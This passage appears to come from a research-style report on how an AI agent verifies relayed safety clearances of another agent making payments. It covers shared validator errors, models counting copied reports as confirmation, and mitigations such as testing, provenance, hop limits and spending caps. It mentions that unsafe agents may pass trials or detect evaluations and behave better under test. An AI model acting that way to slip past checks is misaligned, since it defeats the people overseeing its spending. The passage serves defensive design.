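Adding more validators of the same kind doesn't remove the risk of shared errors. If there is a 5% chance that some feature of R fools every agent running on a given model, and those agents can reach the threshold by themselves, the chance of a false clearance is at least 5%, however many there are. He and Yu also prove that no rule based only on counting votes can guarantee a true verdict if nothing limits shared errors. The rule of waiting for t sources has the same weakness, so it needs support from outside the vote, such as a trusted checker or independent evidence about R.

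### Whether C can recognise copies

The messages may not show whether witnesses are independent. Bara proves this with two identical reports. With C's witnesses, R is 80% likely to be safe if one clearance copied the other and 94% likely if they are independent. The text is the same in both cases, so any single estimate must be at least seven percentage points off in one of them.

Comparing the wording of reports is a poor way to count their sources. Bara tested software that grouped reports by similarity and counted the groups. Changing how the reports presented the same evidence changed the count by 1.4 on average, while quadrupling the number of real sources changed it by only 0.04.

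Language models often treat copies of a report as additional evidence. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), models judged false news reports about invented people and could answer "unsure". The small model phi4 accepted a lie 33% of the time after one report and 96% after three identical copies. Gemini Pro's acceptance rate rose from 11% to 59%, and to 100% when the three reports were worded differently. In a related test, a note that the reports were copies did not significantly affect phi4 or Llama 3.2. The note did change Gemini Flash's answers, but the model still accepted 79% of the lies with three copies and 20% with ten.

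Telling a model to count each source once can make its probability estimates worse. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gave models six reports, three from each of two sources, and stated how closely reports from the same source depended on each other. When the errors in those reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right without the instruction. With it, they followed the instruction perfectly, and their probabilities were typically off by about 21 percentage points. The instruction helped Claude Haiku 5.5 when the reports were exact copies but hurt it when they were independent.

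So the strongest models can do the calculation if someone tells them how dependent the reports are. C usually lacks that information, and guessing how much to discount agreement can make its judgment less accurate. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) finds that discounting the largest group of similar agents improves accuracy when that group is weaker than the others and reduces it when the group is the strongest. If the three agents that share a model are also the only ones able to test payment tools, C would be discounting its best evidence.

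### What C can do besides counting

C has other ways to protect the firm, and each deals with different failures.

| Option | Main cost | Problems it addresses | Problems that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the issuer | Delay; the issuer must be reachable | Rewording, lying relays, copies, fake witnesses, old claims | A mistaken or dishonest issuer |
| Test R | Many trials in a safe setting | Any false claim about what the trials cover | Rare faults; agents that behave better under test |
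| Demand provenance | Every relay must keep records | Hidden copying, lost qualifiers | False records; witnesses with similar models |
| Limit hops | Fewer claims reach C | Errors that build up along a chain | Lies and copying near C; a bad original test |
| Limit R's access | R is less useful | The size of the loss, whatever made the claim false | Harm that the limit doesn't cover |

If C asks the issuer directly, it no longer depends on the relays, but it still has only one source. For the issuer's answer alone to move C from even odds that an agent is safe to more than 20 to 1, an issuer that clears 95% of safe agents must clear fewer than 4.75% of unsafe ones. C's software, rather than its model, should probably decide when to ask, because a model may not detect that it needs to. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), a user's report of what a tool had returned influenced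 most models nearly as much as the tool's own output did.

Testing R directly can take more trials than C expects. If an unsafe R pays without approval in 5% of its dealings, it will pass 20 independent trials 36% of the time. Assuming a safe agent always passes, C would need 59 clean trials to move from even odds that R is safe to odds of 20 to 1. The trials are also informative only if R can't tell them from real purchases, but Tomašev and colleagues cite evidence that models can sometimes detect evaluations.

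Provenance is useful only if C can verify it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models weighed a message differently depending on its claimed source, even when nothing authenticated the claim. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each agent in a chain check the next one and sign a report on it, so C only has to judge how well its neighbour checks. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes tying a validation claim to a named validator that has a credential or has put money at risk. Having money at risk gives the validator a reason to be careful, but only if somebody can later prove the clearance was false.

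A limit on hops is easy to enforce when messages record their route. If each relay has a 5% chance of flipping the verdict, a clearance that multiplied the odds by 4 at its source multiplies them by only 2.1 after five relays. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes a similar limit for permissions, which agents can pass on only a fixed number of times. The limit would make C lose true warnings from distant agents as well as false ones, so C might apply it only to clearances.

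The last option lowers how sure C needs to be that R is safe. If the payment tool caps R's total spending at $200, an unsafe R can cost the firm $200 instead of $2,000, and the odds C needs fall from 20:1 to 2:1. One clearance is then enough, even if every other witness copied it. With a cap of $50, C could use R without any witnesses. Tomašev and colleagues recommend such caps for agents with little reputation, along with permissions that expire when the task ends. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), the ERC-8004 standard for agent registries also adjusts checks to the value at risk, using customer ratings for small jobs and repeating the work or requiring cryptographic proof for large ones.

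The cap has to cover R's total spending, because a limit on each payment would still let R make many small ones. It protects only money, so if R can also read the firm's payroll, the cap won't stop a leak. Each firm's cap limits only that firm's loss. A thousand firms that each risk $50 on the same false clearance could lose $50,000 in total, and none of them has much reason to pay for the test that would have exposed it.
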